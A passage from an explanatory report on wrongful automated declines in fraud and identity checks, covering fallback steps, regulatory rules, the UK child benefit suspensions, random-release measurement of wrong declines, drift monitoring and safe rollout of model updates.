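1. **Another photo,** with specific advice such as "move away from the lamp".
2. **Another document,** such as a driving licence in place of a worn passport.
3. **Another channel,** such as reading the passport's chip with the phone, using an electronic ID or visiting a branch.
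4. **A human,** who can examine the case or talk to the applicant on video.

The steps run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and an applicant without a second document should be able to skip ahead. Retries need a limit because some fraudsters send poor images on purpose. The advice given to applicants also needs limits, because NIST requires services to prevent failed applicants from working out which of their stated details match official records. For example, a service can safely tell an applicant that the photo is too dark, but not that the date of birth is wrong.

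Even with a clear image, the software's result isn't reliable enough for an automatic refusal. NIST allows document-checking software to reject up to 10% of genuine documents and accept up to 10% of forged ones. If 200 of 10,000 applicants submitted forged documents, software at both limits would reject 180 forged documents and 980 genuine ones, so only about 16% of its rejections would be correct.

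Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on the use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* (2022), an EU bank's remote onboarding process should be "interrupted and restarted or redirected to a face-to-face verification" if poor evidence leaves ambiguity or uncertainty that affects the remote checks. It also shouldn't continue after a technical fault or an unexpected loss of connection. If a biometric comparison falls below the required confidence level, the bank should apply additional controls. None of these provisions treats a poor image as a sign of fraud. Banks can avoid much of the problem by accepting certain officially recognised electronic IDs, which count as meeting the guidelines' image-quality requirements.

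NIST covers more kinds of failure but leaves more to the provider. It lists three exceptions to the normal process: the applicant lacks the required documents, a connected service is unavailable, or the applicant can't take a clear picture. NIST requires providers to document how they handle these cases and recommends that they offer a trusted referee, a trained person who can decide based on the applicant's circumstances and other evidence. It also recommends a referee for applicants who fail an automated fraud check online, and the referee must then receive a summary of the checks the applicant failed.

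Providers must offer redress, meaning a way for applicants to complain and have the problem resolved. It must cover failed checks, delays and other difficulties, and be easy to find and use. Providers must also assess whether it resolves complaints. A service could therefore comply with these rules without having a human available when the camera fails, as long as it handles the complaint properly afterwards.

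Quality failures may also affect some groups more than others. NIST allows face matching to perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for applicants overall. If the software fails to match 0.6% of genuine applicants, the rate for a group may not exceed 0.75%. Providers must test this under realistic conditions, including on the devices that applicants are likely to use. NIST's requirements for document photos set no such limit, so a provider could meet them even if owners of old phones fail far more often. If 2% of applicants with new phones and 12% of those with old phones can't get a usable photo, and one applicant in five has an old phone, the overall failure rate is 4%, which would not look unusual.

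### The UK child benefit suspensions

In 2025, the UK tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for thousands of families because travel records seemed to show that they had left the country. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what went wrong. The scheme relied on data matching, not necessarily machine learning, and HMRC says that its staff made each decision to suspend. Although this wasn't auto-decline, it shows how people can lose payments when an organisation treats a gap in its data as evidence against them.

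People who claim child benefit must normally live in the UK. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, compared claims with airline passenger data and flagged people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The data recorded plans to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes a family that received a letter in October 2025 about a trip to Portugal two years earlier, which they had missed because of serious illness. The matching also covered only flights, so somebody who flew out and came back by ferry, or flew from Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic of Ireland, appeared not to have returned.

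The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data alone couldn't establish residence. So in a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for evidence of a UK job before contacting anyone. This cleared 527 of 4,183 people. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible.

The experienced staff weren't available in time for the main rollout in August 2025. HMRC considered the payroll check too complicated for temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. By October HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims. It asked the claimants to prove they lived in the UK. Those who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

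By April 2026, HMRC had cleared 59% of the claimants and found 38% ineligible. The other 3% of cases were still open. A simplified payroll check cleared 5,327 people, more than a fifth of the total, after their payments had stopped. The 59% may be somewhat too high, because HMRC had begun to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

An HMRC official told MPs that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, and that this may have been too few to reveal the problem (PublicTechnology, *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle*, 2026). The rollout included about 800 cases there.

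HMRC saw the pilot's 61% ineligibility rate as support for suspending payments at once. Paying an ineligible family with one child for another month costs about £117 at the 2026–27 rate. Under the break-even rule, if 61% of suspended claimants are ineligible, suspending at once is cheaper as long as it does less than about £183 of harm to each eligible family. In the rollout, 39% of the claimants with a settled outcome were ineligible, which lowers the limit to about £75, or less than three weeks' benefit. Eligible families got their money back, so the harm was the delay, the stress and the work of gathering evidence.

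HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October 2025 and resumed in March 2026 with a different procedure. According to the National Audit Office, it now checks payroll records first, uses ferry and Channel Tunnel data as well as flights, and leaves out claimants from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. It gives claimants at least a month to reply while their payments continue. If they don't reply, it suspends the payments and waits another month before making a final decision. This means some ineligible families will receive an extra month's benefit, but a missing travel record alone no longer stops anyone's payments.

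## How can wrong declines be counted when a declined payment leaves no outcome?

A company can count its wrong declines by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise refuse, then waiting to see which ones turn out to be fraudulent. HMRC learned how many of its suspensions were wrong when claimants sent in proof, but a customer whose card is declined usually pays another way or gives up, so the processor never learns whether the purchase was honest.

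Random release costs money, and its results take weeks to arrive. In the meantime, companies can watch faster signals, such as complaints or changes in the mix of payments, but all of these can be misleading.

### Missing and late labels

Fraud teams call the known outcome of a payment its label. The usual label is the chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes the payment and the bank takes the money back from the merchant. A declined payment moves no money, so nobody can dispute it. This is the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

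Approved payments have gaps too. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, illustrates them with 10,000 frauds among a million payments:

- The network declines 4,000 of them, whose labels never appear.
- Nobody reports another 2,000, for example because the amounts are small.
- The reports on 1,500 more arrive too late for training the next model.
- Of the remaining 2,500, about 200 carry a wrong label.

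The next model therefore trains on data with about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds and an apparent fraud rate roughly a quarter of the true rate. Wrong declines are even harder to count than approved frauds, because a declined honest purchase never leads to the dispute that often eventually follows an approved fraud.

*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual delay in labelling a payment as fraudulent or legitimate at one to six months. Until a dispute arrives, a fraud looks like an honest purchase. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft system whose database marks every payment as legitimate by default and changes the mark only after a chargeback. Banks and human reviewers became stricter when reported fraud rose and more lenient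 when it fell. Because reports come late, they may have been reacting to fraud that was already weeks old.

Missing labels also damage the next model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about his work at Stripe, Manapat described retraining a fraud model after a year with the same method and the same kinds of data. The new model performed much worse in validation because the old one had blocked much of the fraud that the new one needed to learn from. Manapat thought the drop was too large to be explained by fraudsters changing their tactics, a common explanation for such drops. His earlier abstract, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, points out that a new model trained this way will be biased towards the fraud its predecessor missed.

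### Random release

Manapat's solution was to approve a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked. He illustrated it with made-up figures for a million payments, of which 100,000 score above the blocking threshold of 50:

1. The company releases 5,000 of the 100,000 and blocks the rest.
2. Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so decline precision is about 80%.
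3. Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent.
4. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through anyway, which makes 90,000 in total.
5. The model's recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is therefore about 80,000/90,000, or 89%.

When the company trains its next model, it leaves out the blocked payments and counts each released one 20 times. It can also test any number of new models on the same data, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the models that are running.

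According to Stripe's current documentation, the company changes the reported risk score for "a small subset of payments" to measure the model's performance, including its false positive rate and recall, and to collect data for new models. The documentation doesn't give the size of the subset.

If the imaginary processor releases 2% of its 10,000 daily auto-declines, it gets 200 cases a day, of which about 160 are fraudulent. The 95% interval around the estimated precision of 80% is roughly

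± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = ± 5.5 percentage points.

One day of releases therefore gives an estimate of about 1,450 to 2,550 wrong declines. A week narrows the interval to ±2.1 points.

This assumes that all the outcomes are known. Suppose that, as in Dhama's illustration, cardholders report only two-thirds of approved frauds and 62.5% of those reports have arrived. The processor would then see only 67 of the 160 frauds, and precision would appear to be 33%. Relying on that figure, it might suspend a model that was working normally. It should compare each day's releases with earlier ones at the same age, or divide the number of reported frauds by the share normally reported by that age. Neither method works well if cardholders start reporting fraud faster or slower.

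The releases also have to be independent. As Manapat noted, a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. The company should therefore release or block a customer's whole checkout session and count it as one case. If the processor's 200 payments came from 100 sessions of two payments each, the interval could widen to about ±7.8 points.

Finally, the customer's bank can still refuse a payment that the processor releases, so the estimate covers only payments the bank would have approved. This figure is more useful to the processor, because a decline loses no sale if the bank would have refused the payment anyway. But the estimate can change when the bank's policy does, even if the processor's model performs as before. Li and colleagues found that bank approval rates for payments with the same risk score sometimes varied greatly over time.

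### Releasing fewer of the highest scores

Releasing the same share of payments at every score wastes money, because a payment that scores 99 is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommended releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. Each released payment then counts as one divided by its probability of release, so a payment with a 20% chance of release counts as five.

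His example uses four payments with known outcomes:

| Score | Probability of approval | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Fraudulent | 1 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Fraudulent | 5 |

The payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraudulent, so blocking above 50 has a precision of 5/9, or 56%. If the company moved the threshold to 62, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 5/6, or 83%. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but the company can use the same calculation on millions of payments to evaluate a threshold it has never used.

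The next table applies this to the processor's score bands from the earlier section on confidence. Both schemes release 200 payments a day.

| Score band | Auto-declines | Fraudulent | Released at a flat 2% | Released at falling rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 99 | 6,000 | 98% | 120 | 30 (0.5%) |
| 90 to 94 | 3,000 | 67% | 60 | 90 (3%) |
| 85 to 89 | 1,000 | 12% | 20 | 80 (8%) |

The falling scheme is nearly as accurate as the flat one and lets through about 99 frauds a day instead of about 160. If the processor estimates each band separately and then adds the results, the overall precision is accurate to about ±4.3 points with the falling scheme and ±4.1 with the flat one.

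It also narrows the estimate for the lowest band. With 20 releases there, the interval is 12% plus or minus about 14 points, so precision could be above or below the break-even level of 20%. With 80 releases, the margin is about 7 points and the whole interval falls below 20%, so a single day's outcomes would be enough reason for the processor to stop declining payments in that band.

Very low release rates make the estimates unstable. At 0.5%, one honest payment in the top band adds 200 wrong declines to the day's estimate. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window. A company can use bootstrapping to measure this uncertainty. It draws a new sample from its records at random, with repeats, recalculates precision, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The wider the spread of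 the results, the less certain the estimate.

### What release costs, and who pays

A released payment with fraud probability p costs pF − (1 − p)G on average, where F is the loss from an approved fraud and G is the loss from a wrong decline. At 80% precision, with F = €100 and G = €25, this is €80 − €5 = €75. Releasing 200 payments a day at the flat rate costs the processor's side €15,000 a day, which is €16,000 in fraud less €1,000 in wrong declines avoided. The falling rates reduce this to about €7,400.

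Random release costs less as the model gets worse. At the break-even precision of 20%, releasing a payment costs nothing on average, and below that it saves money. Manapat suggested giving the evaluation team a fixed budget for fraud it deliberately lets through, for example $10,000 a month. At €75 each, €10,000 would buy the processor about 133 releases a month, enough for an interval of roughly ±7 points.

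The company that runs the test may not bear the fraud losses. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on e-commerce fraud, notes that a false block harms the buyer, whereas missed fraud harms sellers and the platform. In an ordinary card dispute, the merchant loses the money and often the goods. If the processor releases payments without compensating merchants, the merchants bear most of the €16,000 while the processor gets the data. It would be fairer for the processor to reimburse them or limit the test to merchants who agree to it. Cardholders also have to notice the fraud and dispute it, even if they get their money back.

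In some cases random release is unacceptable:

- **Hard blocks:** for example, payments with a card reported stolen.
- **Identity checks:** an accepted impostor can do damage for months.
- **Irreversible transfers:** the victim may never recover the money.
- **Very large payments:** a single fraud could use up the whole budget.

Wrong declines in each excluded group remain uncounted, so the company needs another way to check that group. It could hold a random sample of cases for human review before any are approved. At €5 each, 200 reviews a day would cost €1,000. An identity service could offer a video interview to a random sample of refused applicants.

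But reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of both the 160 frauds and the 40 honest payments, they will clear 52 of the 200 (16 frauds and 36 honest payments), and the share of wrong declines will appear to be 26% instead of 20%. Li and colleagues report that reviewers found fraud harder to detect when they received fewer fraudulent cases.

The sample has to be random even if the reviewers are excellent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines insurers, who typically investigate the most suspicious claims and can therefore learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. The paper recommends picking claims at random, with a probability proportional to their predicted risk, so that less suspicious claims may also be investigated.

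Some methods try to avoid releasing blocked payments by inferring the missing outcomes. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses payments from a neighbouring risk level as a stand-in for blocked ones. In its tests, the stand-in and the true labels led to the same choice of which group of blocked payments to release, although the stand-in gave a slightly broader range of payments. The paper says this doesn't reveal whether any individual blocked payment was fraudulent.

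Dhama's method starts with a predicted fraud probability and corrects it using the errors on payments with known outcomes. Each error is weighted by one divided by the probability that such a payment was approved, reported and labelled in time. Like the reweighting described earlier, this can't work for scores at which a company declines every payment. Releasing even a small random share of those payments solves this problem, and the company knows the release probability exactly because it chose that probability.

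### Faster signals

While the processor waits for disputes, it can look for signs that honest customers are having trouble.

| Signal | What suggests a wrong decline | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up | The customer passes a check that replaces the decline | Fraudsters with access to the victim's phone can pass; honest customers may give up |
| Appeals | A reviewer overturns the decline | Few customers appeal, and a more visible appeal link raises the count |
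| Complaints | Customers or merchants report refused purchases | Large merchants and regular customers are more likely to complain |
| Repeat attempts | The customer pays with another card, and no dispute follows | Fraudsters also try one stolen card after another |
| Decline rate by segment | Declines jump in a group that normally has little fraud | An attack on that group has the same effect |

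Step-up results are probably the most useful of these, if the company offers the check to a random sample of would-be declines. Suppose 70% of honest customers and 5% of fraudsters pass. Out of 1,000 would-be declines, of which 200 are honest, 180 customers pass. To estimate the honest share, the processor can calculate

(pass rate − fraudsters' pass rate) / (honest pass rate − fraudsters' pass rate) = (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 20%.

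If fraudsters then learn to trick victims into confirming payments, and 15% of fraudsters pass, the overall pass rate rises to 26%. The same formula now gives an honest share of 32%, although the true share has not changed. The processor therefore has to check both pass rates against real outcomes periodically.

Appeals are harder to interpret because the people who appeal aren't typical. If 20 of the processor's 2,000 wrongly refused customers appeal, along with two fraudsters, reviewers may overturn 20 of the 22 declines, but that 91% overturn rate doesn't mean 91% of all declines are wrong. A sudden rise in overturned appeals is still a reason to investigate, as long as the appeal process hasn't changed.

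Solozobov, whose tests on public fraud data appeared earlier, treats complaints, manual reviews and decline rates as signals that lag by days or weeks. These signals also change with policy, season and staffing. When they disagree, he recommends more manual review or a quick check of a sample of recent decisions. The processor could run that check by temporarily raising the release rate in the affected segment.

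Decline rates are available immediately, but the processor has to track them by segment because overall rates can hide a problem, as they did with the failed join. Useful segments include long-standing customers, card country, device type and merchant. A jump in declines among long-standing customers is especially suspicious, though criminals who take over old accounts can also cause one.

AI shopping agents, which make purchases for a customer, could create such a segment. According to Manapat, the inputs to Stripe's model included whether the internet address was in the same country as the card and whether it belonged to a known proxy service. An agent running in a foreign data centre may look suspicious on both counts even if its user is honest. This is conjecture based on how fraud models work, not a measured effect.

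Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents add 20,000 payments a day and the processor declines 2,000 of them, including 100 that are fraudulent. Decline precision is 5% for agents but still 67.5% overall. A 2% random release would include about 40 of the agents' declined payments. If two were fraudulent, the 95% interval for the agents' decline precision would reach about 17%, which is still below break-even. The processor could then stop auto-declining agents' purchases on their score alone and ask the customers to confirm them, but only if it can recognise agents in its data.

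### Monitoring inputs without outcomes

A drift monitor compares current inputs or scores with those from a reference period and requires no labels. To calculate a common measure, the population stability index (PSI), the company sorts payments into groups, such as score bands, and adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all groups, where a is a group's current share of payments and e is its share in the reference period. Many companies treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change, although Solozobov notes that this rule of thumb has little theoretical basis.

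For fraud, the PSI depends heavily on how payments are grouped. If the processor's auto-declines double from 1% to 2% of payments, the PSI for the two groups "declined" and "not declined" is only 0.007. The processor should therefore also track the number of declines and the distribution of scores among would-be declines.

Solozobov's April 2026 tests of such a monitor used the public IEEE-CIS data set, where 3.5% of transactions are fraudulent. He split the data into six 30-day windows, trained a simple model on the first, and introduced artificial changes into the other five. The monitor combined changes in 52 inputs, changes in the scores, and the model's uncertainty. It missed every change that left the inputs unchanged.

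| Artificial change | Windows in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs and changed fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

The last result matters for wrong declines because the relabelled payments look like fraud but count as honest. In the final window, the model's F1 score fell to 0.008, but the monitor's readings were identical to those without the change.

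The perfect detection rates for the other two changes are less impressive than they look. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the monitor's reading was clearly lower than for the same window without the change, but a payment company has no unchanged copy of today's traffic to compare with. The noise in the first window also did not lower the model's F1 score, which was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. An alarm there would have been a reason to investigate, but suspending auto-decline would have been a mistake.

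Solozobov is a single independent author, and these tests cover one data set, artificial changes and a deliberately simple model. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), he repeated the tests on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Again, a change that affected only the outcomes produced no signal. The loans also changed naturally over that period, which pushed the monitor's overall severity score to its maximum in later windows, so the score could no longer show further deterioration.

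### Predicting the model's errors

Instead of looking for any change in the inputs, Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard try to predict when the fraud model will be wrong. Their system, PRODEM, trains a second, more complex model on older payments with known outcomes. This second model receives the same inputs as the fraud model and estimates the probability that the fraud model has made an error. (Solozobov's papers credit PRODEM to other researchers.)

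PRODEM estimates false positives by counting the flagged payments for which it predicts an error. By default, it raises an alert if this number exceeds its baseline by more than 25%. Sethi and colleagues tested it on nine months of data from a large card issuer. They used two months to train the fraud model, one to train the error model and six for testing. A second data set tracked fraud by account.

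PRODEM raised an alert in the fourth test month on both data sets, and the other methods did so in the fifth or sixth. Over the six months, actual false positives rose by 201% for transactions and 173% for accounts. PRODEM estimated increases of 170% and 144%, most of the actual rise. It was less accurate on individual cases, where about a third of the errors it predicted in each data set weren't errors.

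These results on real fraud data are promising, but they don't establish how well PRODEM counts wrong declines. The issuer declined about half of the transactions, and Sethi and colleagues give a fraud rate only for those it approved. The "actual" false positives are therefore probably payments that the model flagged but the issuer approved. Both fraud models also deteriorated badly during the test, so the results don't show how often PRODEM would raise an alert while a model is still working well.

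The error model also needs outcomes from the third month, but some labels take up to six months to arrive, so a live system would have to train on incomplete labels or start later. Once trained, PRODEM uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a new change that affects only the outcomes.

### How soon to raise an alarm

The outcomes of randomly released payments can reveal such a change, but daily samples vary by chance. If the processor runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day, it has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks. A stricter limit reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem.

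The table shows this trade-off for the processor's 200 daily releases, of which about 40 are normally legitimate. The delays are averages and exclude the wait for disputes.

| Alarm if at least | One false alarm about every | Days to detect a fall to 75% precision | Days to detect a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 are legitimate | 20 days | 2 | 1 |
| 58 are legitimate | 2 years | 9 | 1.5 |

The stricter limit prevents nearly all false alarms. It delays detection of the larger fall by only half a day, but delays detection of the smaller one by a week. An alarm that adds up evidence over several days can detect small changes sooner than one that judges each day separately.

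Other sequential alarms limit the chance of a false alarm over the entire monitoring period, however often the company checks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed one that needs relatively few true labels because it also uses a second model's guesses. For the processor, it would work roughly like this:

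1. A second model estimates that 15% of all 10,000 would-be declines are wrong.
2. For the 200 released payments, it estimates 14%, but the real outcomes show 21%.
3. The guesses were 7 points too low, so the processor raises the overall estimate from 15% to 22%.
4. It averages these estimates over time and calculates a cautious lower bound.
5. It raises an alarm if this bound exceeds the normal error rate, also estimated cautiously, by more than a chosen tolerance.

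The correction in the third step makes the estimate right on average even if the guesses are poor. Better guesses make the estimate more precise, which allows an earlier alarm.

In a test with increasingly distorted images, the true error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Zhang and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised one. In a test of a language model, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280. Zhang and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels at about step 530. These experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% over the whole period. A company that wanted a lower probability would generally wait longer for an alarm.

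The method hasn't been tested on fraud, and it responds slowly to a sudden failure because it averages over the whole monitoring period. If 20% of the processor's declines were wrong for 90 days and the share then jumped to 50%, the average would take another 18 days to reach 25%. The method also needs true labels at every step, and a processor that declines every high-scoring payment has no labels for those payments.

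A processor of this size usually waits much longer for disputes than for enough cases, so faster labels could save weeks, while better statistics can save a few days. An issuing bank can text cardholders to ask whether they made a released purchase, and many will answer the same day. A processor usually has no direct contact with cardholders, so it would need the bank's help.

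## How can a model update change error rates, and when should it be rolled back?

An update can suddenly multiply wrong declines, even if the new model is better at telling fraud from honest payments. This usually happens because the new model distributes its scores differently but the threshold stays the same. Correia, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, describe how the fraud-detection company Feedzai updates its models. They warn that a threshold of 0.9 may catch the riskiest 1% of transactions with one version and 5%, or only 0.1%, with the next. Rolling back to the old version is one remedy, but setting a new threshold is often better.

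### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

Engineers usually judge a new fraud model by its AUC, the probability that a random fraudulent payment scores higher than a random legitimate one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that halved all its scores would keep the same AUC, although far fewer payments would reach a threshold of 75. The fraud-score vendor Sift explained in *Models in Disguise* (2017) that engineers who look only at AUC can ship an improvement that badly disrupts customers with fixed thresholds.

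If both versions of the model gave perfectly calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 20% would represent the same fraud risk before and after the update and would not need to change. Sift rejected calibration as a solution because it requires many payments with known outcomes, and few payments fall in the score range that matters most.

The imaginary processor's update goes wrong in this way (the figures are again invented):

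| | Old model | New model | Added by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-declines per day | 10,000 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 8,200 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 2,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Decline precision | 80% | 51% | 3.3% |

The update's added declines stop €20,000 of fraud a day but cost €145,000 in refused honest customers, a net loss of €125,000. A check on average precision would not reveal this loss, because the average is 51%, still far above the 20% break-even. The processor therefore has to compare the precision of the added declines with break-even. That precision is 3.3%, which is too low to justify even review, since reviewing all 6,000 costs €30,000 and approving them costs €20,000 in fraud.

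An update normally also removes some declines. The new model might decline 7,000 payments that the old one approved, 700 of them fraudulent. It might also approve 1,000 that the old one declined, 500 of them fraudulent. The totals and the loss are the same as in the table, but the processor now has two faults to fix. It should stop declining the first group, where precision is 10%, and resume declining the second, where precision was 50%.

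The new model may still rank payments better than the old one. If the processor raises the threshold until the new model declines 10,000 payments a day, 8,100 of them might be fraudulent, 100 more than under the old model. That would save €12,500 a day, which the processor would lose by rolling back.

Decisions can also shift without retraining. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, reports that when a finished model was converted to another file format, rounding moved scores across the alert threshold, which was only 0.000398. The average score change over 303,129 test payments looked harmless, so the paper recommends comparing decisions at the threshold in use.

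### Payments that only the new model gets wrong

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. An early study by Bansal and colleagues measured backward compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. According to *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026), Bansal and colleagues were concerned that changes in a model's behaviour make the people who work with it less productive. A fraud analyst who has learned when to distrust the old model has to learn this again for the new one. In 2020, Srivastava and colleagues showed that updates made without regard to compatibility reduce it.

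For payments, the overall figure can make an update look safer than it is. If the processor's new model still declines everything the old one declined, it preserves about 99.4% of the old model's correct decisions. Nearly all of these are easy approvals, and the remaining 0.6% are the 5,800 wrongly refused customers. The processor should count flips separately among declined payments and in each customer segment.

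An update can improve average accuracy and still cause negative flips, which are errors on cases the old model got right. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares two updates with the same overall change in accuracy, one with negative flips in one case out of ten and the other in three out of ten. A payment company could have the same problem even if its number of wrong declines stays the same. If both models wrongly refuse 2,000 customers a day but only 500 are the same people, the update newly refuses 1,500. These may include regular customers whose payments had always gone through, and who are more likely to complain or leave than the €25 average suggests.

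A model update is most likely to flip decisions on payments near the threshold. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which studies image classification, explains that when the margin between classes is small, a slight shift in the boundary can overturn even confident and correct predictions. It proposes a training method that preserves those margins. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) concludes that no universal signal predicts which individual cases a language model will handle worse after an update. This may or may not hold for fraud models. A company doesn't need to predict the flips if it runs both versions on the same payments and lists the ones they decide differently.

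### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to choose a new threshold that declines the same share of payments as before. A vendor that doesn't know its customers' thresholds can instead remap the scores. Sift's method has three steps:

1. Record how the old model's scores are distributed.
2. Run the new model in the background and record the same for its scores.
3. Replace each new score with the old score at the same rank. If the top 1% began at 75 under the old model and begins at 82 under the new one, 82 becomes 75.

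Remapping the scores keeps their ranking intact, so it doesn't change how well the model separates fraud from legitimate payments. When Feedzai added a third model to a pair that scored payments together, recall rose by 1.1 percentage points at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of legitimate payments flagged) of 1%, with or without remapping. But if Feedzai had kept the old mapping, the scores would have been far from their intended distribution. The paper's text describes the likely result as too few alerts, while a figure caption describes it as too many.

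Remapping needs no fraud labels, but it does need enough payments. Correia and colleagues give the approximate number as

n ≈ z²(1 − a) / (δ²a),

where a is the share of payments above the threshold, δ the tolerated relative error and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. To hold a 1% decline rate to within 5% of its value, a company needs about 152,000 payments. The processor sees that many in four hours, though it should collect at least a week's worth to cover nights and weekends. A merchant with 3,000 payments a day would need seven weeks.

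Both models should score the same payments when the processor maps new scores to old ones. If it records the old scores in a quiet month and the new ones during a fraud attack, the remapped model will score the attack as normal traffic and let much of it through. For a similar reason, Sift fixes the mapping at launch and doesn't keep adjusting it. With constant adjustment, a rule that blocks the top 1% of orders would still block only 1% if fraud rose from 0.95% to 1.5% of orders, so it couldn't catch all the fraud.

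*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) holds the false-positive rate steady instead of the decline rate. Each release is calibrated so that 0.1% of legitimate cases score above 0.5. Declines can then rise when fraud does, without a matching rise in wrong declines. Measuring a 0.1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 64,000 legitimate cases.

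On a public card-fraud data set, the rate in fresh data was 0.1005% against a target of 0.1%. That test used one model and a random split of the data, so it didn't test an actual update. A sample of approved payments would reveal only the processor's 5,800 added wrong declines, not the 2,000 it was already making. To find those, the processor needs to release some declined payments at random.

Sometimes no threshold will work because the new model gives too many payments the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), on language models that grade text, proposes checking first whether the new scores have collapsed onto a few values, then whether the ranking has changed, and finally whether only the scale has moved. If the scores have collapsed, the new version shouldn't go live. The paper's cut-offs are conventions, but the order of the checks makes sense for fraud models too. If the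 processor's new model gives the same top score to 16,000 payments, no threshold can pick out the riskiest 10,000. Berlin found that scores from boosted trees, a common type of model, bunched together in this way at false-positive rates of around 0.1%.

### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the new model scores live payments while the old one still makes the decisions. Before any disputes arrive, the company can see how many payments the new model would decline, in which segments, and whether it receives all its inputs and returns scores in time. The run doesn't show how customers would react to the new declines.

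A shadow run also solves part of the missing-outcome problem. The old model approves the 6,000 payments that only the new one would decline, so disputes eventually reveal how many were fraudulent, except among payments the customer's bank refused. Even early disputes can be enough to judge whether those declines would be worthwhile. If disputes have revealed 50 of the 200 frauds so far, the true number would have to be 24 times the number revealed for declining these payments to break even.

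A company stops getting this evidence when the new model goes live and starts declining those payments. A company that can't wait can run the new model on approved payments from several months ago, if it saved the input data as they were at the time and didn't train the model on those payments. Neither method shows whether the payments that the old model declined were fraudulent.

### A small live share

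The next step is to let the new model decide a small random share of payments. Dadok (2018), in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, describes how Sift compared two models on separate parts of the live traffic, using the relative change in the share of payments above each threshold. An increase of one percentage point gives analysts 5% more work if the review queue grows from 20% to 21% of traffic, but triples their work if it grows from 0.5% to 1.5%. Sift raised a warning only if the whole confidence interval for the change lay outside the acceptable range.

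If the new model handled 1% of the processor's traffic, it would decline about 160 of 10,000 payments on the first day, compared with 100 expected under the old model. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 37% to 87%, so the processor can be confident within a day that the decline rate has risen sharply. It would lose €1,250 a day during the test, compared with €125,000 if the new model handled all traffic.

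Unlike a shadow run, a trial on a small share of live payments produces complaints, appeals and repeat attempts. The company should assign each customer, rather than each payment, to one version of the model. Otherwise a customer declined by the new model may try again and reach the old one, which hides the problem. A small trial gives little evidence about small segments. At a 1% share, a merchant with 500 payments a day contributes only about five. A jump in declines alone doesn't show whether the new model has caught more fraud or refused more honest customers.

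### Automatic rollback

Fraudsters adapt, so fraud teams retrain and redeploy their models more often than other teams do. For this reason, *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) argues that safety measures at deployment have to be efficient and automated. An automatic rollback restores the old model when a metric crosses a set limit, for example when declines rise more than 25% above the old model's.

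The choice of measure can determine whether an update exceeds a limit. A sample requirement from arc42, a software-architecture project, sets a limit of 0.20 on the population stability index of the fraud scores. The index for the processor's update would be only 0.003 if payments were grouped just as declined or not declined.

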